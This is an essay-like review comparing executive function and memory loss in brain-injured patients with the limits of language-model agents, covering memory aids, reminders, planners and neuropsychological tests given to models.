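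Here b is how much the score changes with each IQ point, and d is the difference in score between a patient and a healthy person with the same fluid intelligence. If d is close to zero, the loss of fluid intelligence accounts for the patients' deficit.

On card sorting, the patients made 4.9 more errors than healthy people. The published correlation implies that people made about a third of an error fewer for each extra IQ point. The patients' IQs were 13 points lower, which predicts about 4.3 extra errors, nearly the whole difference.

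A smaller group of 21 patients and 25 healthy people took further tests. In the Hotel task, which is based on the Six Elements Test, a person has 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as compiling bills and sorting coins, and should ideally spend three minutes on each. The score is the total deviation from that ideal. Someone who spent all 15 minutes on one job would be 12 minutes over on that job and three minutes short on each of the other four, a total of 24 minutes, or 1,440 seconds. In a test of social judgement, people read short stories and said whether a character had made a faux pas, an unintentionally hurtful remark.

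| Test | Frontal patients | Healthy people | Significant deficit after adjusting for fluid intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (errors) | 12.9 | 8.0 | No |
| Verbal fluency (words) | 34.1 | 42.1 | No |
| Iowa Gambling Task (good minus bad choices) | −1.2 | 13.8 | No |
| Hotel task (seconds from ideal) | 585 | 319 | Yes |
| Faux pas (out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | Yes |
| Explaining proverbs (out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.7 | Yes |
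| Ending a sentence with an unrelated word (out of 6) | 3.9 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Tapping or holding back on a signal (out of 3) | 2.5 | 2.9 | Yes |

In the card sorting test that Roca and colleagues used, the examiner says when the rule has changed, and frontal patients were no more likely than healthy people to keep sorting by the old rule. Milner's patients had to notice the change for themselves, and many kept sorting by the old rule. Fluid intelligence may therefore explain how well patients work out a new rule without explaining why they keep using an old one.

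The fluency result is weaker still. By the same calculation, lower fluid intelligence predicts about five of the eight words by which the patients fell short. The remaining three-word gap was not statistically significant, but it may still be real. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports a clear fluency deficit in frontal patients even after adjusting for fluid intelligence. Patients with damage on the left also produced fewer words than those with damage on the right, although their fluid intelligence did not differ significantly. A later study, *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex*, concludes that fluency does not reduce to fluid intelligence. These findings and Milner's original difference between left and right make it likely that fluency also depends on something more specific.

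### One capacity or an average of many?

Fluid intelligence may not be a single ability, even where it accounts for a deficit. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that a general intelligence score reflects many separate processes working together. Roca and colleagues derived a prediction from this idea. Suppose the score is the average of two abilities, X and Y, each normally 100. An injury lowers a patient's X to 80 but leaves Y unchanged, so his score is 90. Healthy people who score 90 will typically have about 90 on both abilities, so the patient will be about ten points worse than them on X and ten points better on Y.

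Roca and colleagues saw little sign of this pattern, since no group of patients did unusually well on some tests for their level of fluid intelligence. But if the score averaged ten abilities instead of two, losing 20 points on one would lower it only from 100 to 98. The patient would then be two points better than matched people on each of the other nine, a difference too small for a study of this size to detect. Each test may also draw on several of the abilities at once, which would make the pattern even harder to see. Roca and colleagues accept that what now looks like a single capacity may prove to be several when tests isolate each ability better.

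They also asked whether the deficits that fluid intelligence could not explain had a common source. People who did worse than expected on one of the five remaining tests tended to do worse on the others. The median correlation was 0.30 for patients and healthy people together, but only 0.14 among the patients alone. Combining the groups would produce some correlation even if the deficits were unrelated, because the patients did worse on all five tests. The patients with the largest unexplained deficits tended to have damage near the front of the right frontal lobe, which fits the evidence linking the frontal pole to multitasking.

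### Dementia and multiple sclerosis

Roca and several of the same colleagues repeated the analysis in 35 people with frontotemporal dementia, which damages the frontal lobes and changes the personality (Roca, Manes and colleagues, 2013, *Intelligence and executive functions in frontotemporal dementia*). Fluid intelligence again explained the deficits in card sorting and fluency, but not those in the Hotel task or in recognising a faux pas.

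This time the deficit on the Iowa Gambling Task also remained. The disease affects the lower middle prefrontal cortex early, while few of the patients in the 2010 study had damage there. Some people may therefore do badly at the task because they have trouble learning about the decks, and others because they are drawn to risky choices.

After adjustment for general ability, only the 19 patients with more advanced dementia did significantly worse than healthy people on the Hotel task. Before adjustment, the 16 patients with milder dementia also did worse on it, but not significantly worse on card sorting or fluency, which by itself would look like a selective early loss.

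In *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis*, Goitia, Bruno and colleagues (2020) compared 42 healthy people with 36 people who had multiple sclerosis, a disease that strips the insulation from nerve fibres. The patients had clearly lower fluid intelligence, which accounted for their deficits in card sorting and fluency but not in recognising a faux pas. To the researchers' surprise, the patients were not significantly worse on the Hotel task. They should have been if the task mainly requires fluid intelligence. But they averaged 66 seconds further from the ideal timing than the healthy people, so they may have had a small deficit that the study could not confirm.

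These studies did not all measure the same thing. Goitia and colleagues used a single puzzle test, while the dementia study averaged a set of tests that included several memory tests. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* used a set with no test of reasoning about new problems. That set included a test of joining numbers in order, and one of the deficits it accounted for was on a harder version of that test, in which people alternate between numbers and letters. The replications are good evidence that the Hotel task requires something that general mental ability doesn't supply, but weaker evidence that the ability behind the card sorting deficits is fluid intelligence in particular.

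### Three tasks that should have gone together

Smith and colleagues, including Roca and Duncan, found evidence against the view that people have a general problem-solving capacity and a separate component for managing goals. They analysed data from 32 patients, whose lesions were in many parts of the brain, and 30 healthy people.

Their shorter Hotel task allowed nine minutes for three jobs. The patients deviated from the ideal division of time by an average of 335 seconds, and the healthy people by 158.

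A second test, Situations, asked people to judge what characters in 12 everyday stories should do and how they would feel. In one story, published with a 2021 preprint by Smith and colleagues, a woman arrives at a party without her phone and can't remember the flat number. She can ring a neighbour's bell, go home, or look around for another guest. The researchers counted looking around as correct. They considered ringing the bell second best but still scored it as an error. Patients gave wrong answers 17 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for healthy people, and took about 50 percent longer to answer.

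The third test, Switch Time, isolated one possible problem in the Hotel task, getting so absorbed in a job that one forgets to move on. People judged either whether a pictured object would fit in a shoebox or whether adding the letter "a" would complete a word. They had to switch tasks when a shape on the screen changed slightly. Healthy people switched as quickly after 12 turns at one task as after four, but patients took about two-thirds of a second longer after 12.

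Adjusting for fluid intelligence did not remove any of these deficits, and the amount of damage to the multiple-demand network did not predict them. Damage to the default mode network was almost unrelated to performance on any of the three tests, although Smith and colleagues had thought it might explain the deficits. This network is active when people let their minds wander or imagine scenes, and it includes much of the lower middle prefrontal cortex.

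The deficits were also only weakly related to one another. Patients' scores on the Hotel task correlated 0.23 with their errors on Situations and −0.01 with their slowing on Switch Time. The six patients who did worst relative to their fluid intelligence had lesions scattered across the brain.

Smith and colleagues conclude that realistic tasks are sensitive to brain damage because they require so many abilities, and that different patients fail them for different reasons. For example, suppose an injury has a 5 percent chance of damaging each ability, independently of the others. About 10 percent of patients will fail a test that needs two abilities, but 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, will fail one that needs 20, even if none of the 20 is an ability to manage the rest. In practice, abilities also interact, so a person who reads slowly has less time left to watch the clock.

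### Many causes or one manager?

The results fit this explanation well, but they don't rule out a dedicated component for managing goals. Of the three tests, only the Hotel task required people to decide for themselves when to move on. In Switch Time they moved on at a signal, and in Situations the story and the possible answers stayed on the screen. E.V.R. gave sensible answers to questions about social situations, so he might well have passed Situations even though he couldn't organise his own afternoon. A person who had lost only the ability to manage goals unprompted might fail only the Hotel task, and scores on the three tests would then be unrelated.

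Even the Hotel task may have missed some of these people. After every seven items, participants came to a sheet with a slightly different instruction, such as to point to a window. Smith and colleagues added these interruptions because an earlier study had found that occasional sounds helped patients return to their overall goal. If the sheets had a similar effect, they would have helped the patients whose only trouble was forgetting to switch.

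The weak correlations are uncertain too. With 32 patients, an observed correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.54. Unreliable tests also make correlations look smaller than they are:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B).

If each test has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.3. The Switch Time score is probably unreliable because it is the difference between two results, each based on only eight switches.

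A better experiment would use several tasks with different content, each in two versions. In one version the person would decide when to switch jobs, and in the other an examiner would tell them when. The difference between a person's two scores would measure how much worse they do without prompts, since the bills, coins and arithmetic would be equally hard in both. If there is a dedicated component, the same patients should do much worse without prompts in every task, do well with them, and tend to have damage in the same place, perhaps the frontal pole. If Smith and colleagues are right, the difference between a patient's scores in one task should not predict much about the difference in another, and many patients should do badly even with prompts.

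Such an experiment would need many more patients, because it takes about 85 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Both explanations could also be correct for different people. A specific loss is more likely in Shallice and Burgess's three patients, who did well on intelligence tests, than in the mixed group that Smith and colleagues recruited. Until someone does the experiment, a low score on the Hotel task by itself is poor evidence that a patient has lost the ability to manage goals.

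### Open-ended problems and memory loss

People with amnesia can often solve a shape puzzle because all the information they need is on the page. K.C., for example, reasoned normally about abstract problems. But everyday problems often have no single right answer, and much of the relevant information is not in view.

Psychologists study social problem solving with means-end problems about imaginary situations. For example, they might tell people that two friends quarrelled and later made up, then ask what happened in between. *Creativity and Memory*, an article on how remembering contributes to new ideas, cites work by Sheldon, McAndrews and Moscovitch (2011) and a later study which found that more effective solutions contained more episodic detail, the kind people use to describe particular events. A person who remembers how she once ended a quarrel with her sister can adapt what worked.

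The association suggests that poor episodic memory makes open-ended problems harder, but does not prove it. People who talk more may give more details and more useful steps. People can also find a workable answer using general knowledge, since most adults know that an apology helps. Mullally and Maguire also found that people with hippocampal damage could still think of alternatives when asked about past events.

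An amnesic person's solutions may be worst when the problem involves people he has met since his injury. If H.M. had quarrelled with a new neighbour, he might have known that people usually accept an apology, but not remembered that he had already apologised twice.

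## Can an outside aid replace a missing part?

If H.M. had written down his first apology, he could have checked before making a second. Psychologists call this compensation: restoring performance with an outside aid or another ability, without repairing the one that was lost. The better it works, the less the missing component matters. A woman who can't remember appointments but always keeps them by using a diary still has a poor memory, though it no longer limits her much.

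A language model also relies on an outside aid for memory, since it retains nothing from one call to the next unless software puts it back into the context window. If a text file is enough to replace lasting memory, anyone who argues that a model is harmless because it lacks such memory must assume that nobody will give it a file.

### J.C.'s notes and timers

J.C. was a 20-year-old law student when an aneurysm burst on an artery supplying the back of his brain. When he was admitted for rehabilitation, he reportedly could not remember anything from one minute to the next. Over the next ten years he built a system of notes and timers. *Coping with amnesia* (Wilson, J.C. and Hughes, 1997) describes how the system developed, using notes kept by J.C., his aunt and his clinical psychologist.

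J.C. relied on alarms to know when to do something, and on notes to know what to do and what he had already done. During the day he spoke into a small tape recorder, and in the evening he wrote up what he would need later. He came to live alone and support himself, which few people with such severe amnesia manage.

The system stored information for J.C., but he had to run it. He had to predict what he would want to know next week, record it in a form he would understand, and notice when part of the system was failing. These tasks require executive functions, and his had survived. He also had to learn to use the system without remembering his practice sessions. Habit learning probably helped, as it helped H.D. learn her job. His case is good evidence that notes can make up for severe memory loss, but he was young and able and had years of help, so it doesn't show how often they do.

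### Who makes good use of memory aids?

In *Who makes good use of memory aids?*, Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2003) interviewed 101 people with memory problems after brain injury, along with their carers. Most relied on calendars, wall charts and notebooks, and few used electronic organisers. People who used more aids tended to be more independent. The aids may have helped them become more independent, but people who were already coping better may also have found aids easier to use.

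The best predictors of who used memory aids were age, time since the injury, how many aids the person had used before it, and a measure of attention. Attention overlaps with executive functions, so its link with aid use gives some support to the idea that a person needs executive functions to use a memory aid. But the links with time since the injury and earlier use of aids suggest that practice and old habits matter too, since someone who always kept a diary has less to learn.

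To use a memory aid, people also need to know that their memory is poor, according to *Memory rehabilitation*, a review of treatments. Someone who believes he will remember a dentist appointment has no reason to write it down.

There is less evidence about people who have lost both memory and executive functions. This combination is common in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and poor nutrition. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff’s Syndrome* notes that researchers had tested many memory treatments only in people with mild or moderate problems, and did not know whether Korsakoff patients with extensive executive problems could learn to use aids.

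Some people with both kinds of loss do benefit if the aid prompts them. *Google Calendar* describes J.A., a 43-year-old man who had severe memory problems and impaired executive functions after an assault. He had missed important hospital appointments and relied on his family to remember things for him. He forgot less when an online calendar sent alerts to his phone. The alerts arrived even if he had forgotten about the calendar, whereas a notebook helps only if its owner remembers to open it.

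People with poor memory can also learn to operate such devices. One training programme taught ten people with moderate to severe memory impairment to use a smartphone or pocket computer. The trainers gave enough help at first to prevent mistakes and then gradually withdrew it. All ten learned to use the device independently, and their everyday functioning improved.

*AppReminders*, a report on a small trial of a reminder app, cites a meta-analysis that compared prompting devices with usual care or a paper diary. Across 147 people, the devices improved memory performance by 1.27 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a device did better than about 90 percent of those without one. However, 147 people is a small sample for a meta-analysis.

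Intact executive functions therefore seem to matter more when the patient has to manage the aid, as J.C. did, than when a device or another person controls when the patient is reminded.

### The NeuroPage trial

NeuroPage was a service in which a computer sent reminders to a pager worn on the belt, using messages and times the wearer had agreed in advance. Wilson, Emslie and colleagues tested it with 143 people aged 8 to 83 who had memory or executive problems (*Reducing everyday memory and planning problems by means of a paging system*, 2001).

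*A randomised control trial to evaluate a paging system* (Wilson, Emslie and colleagues, 2005) gives separate results for the 63 participants with traumatic brain injury. Each participant chose everyday tasks to be reminded of, and the researchers recorded how many they completed during a two-week baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned people to have the pager for seven weeks or to wait, after which the groups swapped. They measured task completion again in the last two weeks of each period.

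| Period | Pager first | Pager second |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.1% of tasks done | 47.9% |
| First seven weeks | 71.8% (with pager) | 49.1% (waiting) |
| Next seven weeks | 67.2% (pager returned) | 73.6% (with pager) |

The first group improved by 24.7 percentage points while the waiting group improved by 1.2, so natural recovery and researchers' attention explain little of the gain. The waiting group improved by almost the same amount as the first when it later received pagers. Participants knew when they had a pager, though, and may have tried harder because of it.

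After returning their pagers, people in the first group still completed 20.1 percentage points more of their tasks than at baseline, which was about four-fifths of their original gain. Seven weeks of reminders to take a tablet after breakfast may have trained a habit, so that breakfast itself became the reminder. Such a habit would replace the pager for taking tablets, but not for remembering a dental appointment that comes up twice a year.

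Jessica Fish and colleagues reported in 2008 that the trial's 36 stroke patients also did better with the pager but returned to baseline after giving it back. These patients had poorer executive functions than the people with head injuries, which may be why they didn't form lasting routines. But they were also older and had been injured more recently, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

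The trial is strong evidence that reminders work, but it gives little evidence about which component they replace. A "feed the cat" message will help a woman who has forgotten the cat, as well as one who knows that the cat needs feeding but is absorbed in a crossword.

### Reminders without instructions

An alert that carries no instruction can help separate these cases. In 2002 Tom Manly and colleagues gave the Hotel task to ten people with brain injuries and occasionally sounded a tone while they worked. The tone was meant to interrupt the current job and turn their attention to the overall goal, but it did not indicate which job to do next. They divided their time better with the tones than without them, and no longer did significantly worse than healthy people.

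A bare tone can help only someone who still has the goal in memory, so the result suggests that these patients' trouble was closer to goal neglect than to forgetting. H.M. might have heard the tone in the middle of a long task and had no idea what it was for. With the tones, the patients did not differ significantly from healthy people, but an experiment with only ten patients could have missed a remaining deficit. The experiment also measured the tones' effect only while they were in use.

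Smith and colleagues later compared two kinds of sheet. One kind told people to point to a window, and the other was yellow and only had to go on the same pile as the previous item. If people need to break away from the current job before they can think of the larger goal, the window sheets should have helped more, but the researchers found no difference.

This does not contradict Manly's result, because Smith and colleagues had no version without interruptions, so both kinds of sheet may have helped, or neither. Each person also did the task twice, and many, especially the healthy people, improved their strategy the second time. That would make a small difference between the sheets harder to see. Neither sheet referred to the goal of dividing time among the jobs. A tone may work because people take it as a signal to think about what they are doing, while a request to point to a window only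 gives them another thing to do.

### If-then intentions

A person can also prepare a mental reminder. Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015), in *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, review research on plans of the form "If I encounter situation Y, then I will do Z". For example, "If I pass the red postbox, I will post the letter" is an if-then intention, whereas "I will post the letter today" is an ordinary one. In theory, the if-then plan makes the postbox easier to notice and links it to posting the letter, so that seeing the postbox is enough to start the action.

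In one experiment, people had to collect a food coupon on their way to a cafeteria. Of those who had planned when, where and how to do it, 80 percent did so, compared with 50 percent of those who had only formed the goal. A meta-analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants found that this kind of planning had an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations.

If-then plans should suit people with frontal damage who can respond to a cue but have trouble remembering an intention unprompted, like the frontal pole patients Volle and colleagues tested. In a 2001 study, Angelika Lengfelder and Peter Gollwitzer asked frontal patients to press a key for some stimuli and hold back for others. The patients responded faster to a particular stimulus if they had made an if-then plan about it.

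That result is encouraging, but pressing a key a little sooner is much simpler than completing a list of errands. In a study closer to everyday needs, people with memory impairments forgot fewer intended actions during a general knowledge test when they had made if-then plans. Wieber and colleagues also list studies in which such plans helped stroke survivors and people with epilepsy take their medication as prescribed.

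The plans may not run as automatically as the theory suggests. A meta-analysis of prospective memory studies found that people who used them were slower at whatever else they were doing, perhaps because they were still watching for the cue. That could be a problem for a patient with little attention to spare. One study of how long the effect lasts found that people still recalled the cues in their plans better after two days, a much shorter period than the seven weeks in the pager trial.

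### Notes for AI agents

Wheeler and Jeunen (2025), in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, compare language models to procedural memory, the kind that lets an amnesic person improve at mirror drawing. They point out that each call to a model starts afresh, and that even a long context window eventually fills up. Retrieval software can search a store of documents and copy relevant passages into the context window, but they think this falls well short of human memory because the passages stay fixed while the model works. They propose a separate program that learns what each customer responds to and passes a short summary to the model.

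The article is right that a language model by itself doesn't carry anything over between calls. But the comparison with procedural memory is misleading, because language models also contain a great deal of factual knowledge, which mirror drawing does not require. The article also doesn't measure how well an agent performs with and without the proposed program, so we can't tell from it how much of the problem simpler aids would solve.

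Prateek Chhikara and colleagues, who develop memory software called Mem0, published a more informative test in 2025. They asked a model questions about long conversations held over many sessions. With the whole conversation in its context window, the model answered about 73 percent of the questions correctly. With only the notes that their software had extracted, it answered about 67 percent correctly, while processing less than a tenth as much text. Because the conversations fitted into the window, the test measures how much the notes lost, but not how much they would help with a record too long to fit.

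Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested note files in agents doing long searches. It reported in September 2025 that automatically clearing old search results from the context window improved performance by 29 percent. When the agent could also save notes to files, the improvement was 39 percent, so performance was about 8 percent higher than with clearing alone (1.39 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 1.08). Anthropic gave only relative gains, not the underlying scores, so the 39 percent improvement could be a rise from 20 to about 28 percent or from 60 to about 83 percent.

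Most of that gain came from removing text. Unlike J.C., who had too little information from his past, these agents seem to have been hampered more by having too much of theirs in view.

### Separate planners

In 2025, Taylor Webb and colleagues described the final version of a planner they had built, inspired by the prefrontal cortex. It calls the same language model separately to break the problem into subgoals, propose moves, check them against the rules, predict where each move would lead, and rate the result. The software uses the answers to search through possible sequences of moves before it chooses a move.

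They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi with three discs. The language model GPT-4 solved 11 percent of the problems by itself, 46 percent when given worked examples, and 74 percent with the separate roles. Since every role used the same model, the improvement came from how the software organised its work and from the extra calls to the model, not from new knowledge.

The software may have helped GPT-4 without supplying a missing planner. A model can fail this puzzle by making illegal moves, and a rule-checker would fix that without looking ahead. GPT-4 also dates from 2023. In 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that newer models, trained to reason at length before answering, could solve the three-disc version without any separate modules. An aid that made a large difference to one model may be unnecessary for a later one.

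The Apple researchers also tried giving models a written procedure for solving the puzzle, so that the models only had to follow it. The models still began to fail at about the same number of discs. If finding the plan had been the main difficulty, the procedure should have helped. The models may have had trouble carrying out a long sequence of moves accurately, although critics pointed out that the largest puzzles required answers longer than the models were allowed to write.

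### Repeating the goal

Developers often try to keep an AI agent working toward its goal by restating the goal. The makers of Manus, an agent released in 2025, had it keep rewriting a to-do list as it worked, so that the remaining tasks were always near the end of its context window. They did not publish a comparison with the same agent working without the list.

The closest measurements come from conversations with language models. In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues gave models the same tasks with the requirements either all in one message or spread over several. Performance was on average 39 percent lower when the requirements were spread out, even though all of them were in the context window by the end. They found that models often guessed at a complete answer too early and then stuck with it.

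They also tested two kinds of reminder. GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, scored about 93 percent when it received all the requirements at once and about 59 percent when they were spread over several messages. Repeating all the earlier requirements in every new message raised the lower score to about 65 percent. A single recap at the end raised it to about 77 percent, but the user has to know that no more requirements are coming.

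So reminders recovered between a sixth and a half of the loss. The recap helped even though it added no information, much as Manly's tones helped people who already knew their task. But these models did not have the full goal at the start, and the conversations were short. An agent that has known its goal for hours and drifts from it may respond differently.

### Deciding what to write, when to look and what to trust

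John Mills, a man with severe amnesia whom The Independent interviewed with his wife Jackie, could not use a notebook because he did not remember he had one. They also tried photographing what he did during the day. When Jackie showed him the photographs and asked if he remembered, he said "vaguely", as he did about most things.

Other people have trouble producing useful notes. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II* says there is no evidence that H.M. made or used reminders, and suggests that he may have found notes hard to write and later to understand. This explanation is only a conjecture, and H.M. also had people to remind him.

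C.W. became profoundly amnesic after a brain infection in 1985. According to *The Man Who Has Just Woken Up* (Wilson, 2006), he had believed for twenty years that he had only just woken up, and he recorded the moment in his diary many times a day. He often crossed out the earlier entries. He could see that they were in his handwriting, but he did not believe that he had been awake when he wrote them. His full written record of his days was no use to him because he did not trust it.

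AI agents depend on similar decisions. Software can load an agent's notes at the start of every session, which would have solved John Mills's problem. It is harder to specify in advance what the agent should write down, since nobody knows which details of today's work will matter next week. An agent can also make the opposite mistake from C.W.'s and trust a note it shouldn't. If it records that it backed up a database when the backup failed, it may later delete the original because of that note.

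Wheeler and Jeunen give the example of a customer service system that retrieves two conflicting estimates of when a parcel will arrive. If each estimate were dated, the system could usually tell which one to believe. The false note about the backup is more dangerous because nothing in the file contradicts it, so the agent would find the mistake only by checking the backup itself.

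## Which of these parts do current AI agents lack?

Note files, separate planners and repeated goals are attempts to supply things that a language model seems to lack. An early list of these appears in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023) by Seth Herd, who had studied how the brain produces executive function for about twenty years. He compared a language model to a person who handles language superbly but has no executive function, episodic memory, senses or goals.

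Herd thought the person using a language model acted as its executive function. She had a goal, wrote a request, judged the answer and tried again if it was poor. AutoGPT, a scaffold released in 2023, automated these steps. It called a language model to break the user's goal into subgoals, took an action, then called the model again to judge whether it had achieved the subgoal. It also saved text files and copied relevant ones back into the context window. Herd likened the files to episodic memory and the context window, roughly, to working memory. AutoGPT often got stuck in loops or sidetracked, which reminded him of people with damage to the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia.

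This was a fair description of models in early 2023, but agents have since gained several of the missing parts, some of them through training. Herd wrote that a language model could not stop to predict the results of a choice before making it. Since 2024, companies have trained models to reason at length before they answer, which lets them make such predictions. Many newer models also take in images and sound. Lasting memory still comes mainly from scaffolds, because a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) normally stay fixed once people start using it.

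### A profile of two models

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure what was still missing. They defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of studies of how people's scores on different mental tests go together. Ten broad abilities count for ten points each. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. These are the scores closest to the abilities that patients lose:

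| Ability | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving new problems | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Planning (part of solving new problems) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Card sorting (part of solving new problems) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Working memory | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Working memory for text (part of working memory) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 10 | 4 | 4 |

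GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of the gain came from storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this gap as a form of amnesia. They call long context windows and document searches "capability contortions", or ways of using one strength to cover for a weakness elsewhere. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Hiscott argue that memory storage was the only gap that needed a breakthrough, and that ordinary engineering would probably close the others. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028.

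The zero result is a reasonable measure of what the two models could retain by themselves, but it is much less informative about what an agent can do with a note file. Similarly, testing J.C.'s memory without his notebooks would not have shown that he could live alone.

The profile also covers less of executive function than it seems to. The sample planning task is to arrange a 14-day trip to three cities, given the available flights and the dates of a meeting. A patient like E.V.R. might well have solved it, since he did well when someone else set the problem. Nothing on the list resembles the Six Elements Test, where a person has to decide when to leave one job for another. The closest item tests whether a model applies a user's preferences "consistently and unprompted over time", and it counts towards memory storage. A model would lose the points whether it had forgotten the preference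 or could state it but ignored it.

Other researchers objected to how the total is calculated. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, pointed out that a system with no lasting memory could still earn nine points for processing speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) used a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, so one very low score pulls the result down sharply. GPT-5 got 100, 0, 25 and 50 percent on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is about 44 percent, but the geometric mean is about 2 percent, and it would be zero if the calculation didn't replace the 0 with a tiny number.

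This correction goes too far for an agent that works with text. GPT-5's zero was for remembering sounds, which an agent doesn't need to do to write software. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total, which avoids both problems. But in August 2026 their project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so we can't use the profile to find out what the newest models lack.

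### Card sorting without a frontal lobe

Some researchers have given language models the same tests that neuropsychologists give patients. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, tested three models from 2024 on card sorting. Each test had 64 cards and, as in Milner's version, the models weren't told when the rule changed. The researchers varied whether the models saw pictures of the cards or read descriptions of them, and whether they had to answer immediately or could reason step by step. The table gives the average number of rules each model completed. Thirty healthy people averaged 4.7.

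| Model | Immediate answer, text | Step by step, text | Step by step, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.4 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

The same model could look severely impaired or healthy on a card-sorting test, depending on whether it could write out its reasoning. If it writes that sorting by colour has just failed and that it will try shape, the new rule is in its context window when it chooses a card, whereas a person can keep the rule in mind without writing it down.

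Card sorting is a famous test, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of it. Hao and colleagues therefore made a disguised version about alien planets, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers. The results were much the same, which is good evidence that the models had not just memorised the usual wording. However, they could still have learned from descriptions of the test that the rule tends to change after a run of correct answers.

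Hao and colleagues also asked the models to play patients with various impairments, and the models did so convincingly. The researchers suggest that the models may have a cognitive architecture similar to the brain's, at least for switching rules, but that doesn't follow, because an actor who has read about frontal patients can imitate one without having frontal lobe damage.

### People forget, models misread

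The models that Hao and colleagues tested were already old when Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used card sorting, a set of puzzles in which the player works out the missing piece of a pattern, and a test of spatial working memory. In the easier version of the spatial test, a token is hidden in one of eight boxes. The player opens boxes until she finds it, and it then moves to a box that has not yet held it. She has to avoid boxes that have already held a token and boxes that she has found empty since the last move. The score is

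(tokens found ÷ tokens available) × (1 − avoidable errors ÷ valid guesses).

A player who finds six of the eight tokens and makes ten avoidable errors in 40 guesses scores 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

When the tests were given as text, the best models matched or exceeded people on all three. Their success on the pattern puzzles is less impressive because people found the text version hard. Nine volunteers solved about 44 percent of the text puzzles, whereas people in earlier research had solved 81 percent of the picture version. Still, these results leave little reason to doubt that the best models of 2025 could switch rules and keep track of a changing situation described in words. They also suggest that GPT-5's zero for card sorting in the AGI profile resulted from how the test was presented.

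The models had much more trouble with pictures. In the spatial test, people who had to remember their own moves scored about 0.96 on the easy picture version and 0.88 on the hard one. They scored about 0.98 when they had a written record of their moves. The models always had this record, but several scored close to zero on the hard version. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models have trouble using information they already have, rather than holding it in mind as people do.

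The first half of that conclusion is convincing, but the second is doubtful for the best models. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the pictures. The text added no new information and required the same reasoning, so GPT-5 had probably been misreading the pictures. Some errors the researchers count as failures to keep track, such as opening a box already found empty, could also come from misreading which box is which. Khoja and Hiscott reach a similar view of other visual puzzles, because enlarging a puzzle without changing its logic made models do much worse.

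In card sorting with pictures, weaker models made most of their mistakes after they had found the right rule, when they either drifted away from it or went back to one that had already failed. Automatic notes restating the current rule and the latest feedback seemed to help on the harder picture version, though the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. The notes made no reliable difference in the spatial test.

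### Strong memory, weak control?

Several studies have found that language models have a good memory for what is in front of them but poor control over their responses, a pattern that resembles frontal damage. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually scored above human norms on working memory tests, but that models with better working memory did not do better on other executive tests or on problem solving. It suggests that models may have trouble holding back automatic responses and adapting when information changes. Models trained to reason before answering only partly overcame these problems.

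The Stroop test measures how well people hold back a habitual response. A person sees the word "red" printed in blue and has to name the colour of the ink, though reading the word is easier. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models on text versions of 13 psychological tests, including a Stroop test in which a written label gave the ink colour. The models got 93 percent right when the word and the colour matched but 56 percent when they conflicted, while people fell from 98 to 93 percent. When the two conflicted, models answered with the word itself 38 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people.

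This failure of inhibition may be less serious than it looks, because 51 of the 54 models had to answer without reasoning first, and Hao's card sorting results show how much difference that can make. On a test of whether a letter matches the one two places back, most models could hardly tell true matches from near misses, but the three that reasoned first did better than people.

More capable models have also failed a Stroop test. According to Neuroscience News, GPT-4o named 91 percent of the colours correctly on very short lists of words but only 15 percent on lists of 40, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also failed on longer lists. In PsyPost's *Advanced AI models suffer a near total collapse on classic psychology test*, a researcher named Patel says he wanted to know whether the "attention" mechanism in language models does what human attention does, including controlling automatic responses.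 Long lists make this control hard to judge because a model can also lose its place among 40 words. The fall in accuracy is evidence of poor inhibition only if the same model does well on equally long lists where the words and colours match.

GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro all came out in 2025, and companies have released stronger models since. The results above are evidence of how models have failed, but only weak evidence that the best agents of late 2026 still lack inhibition or flexibility.

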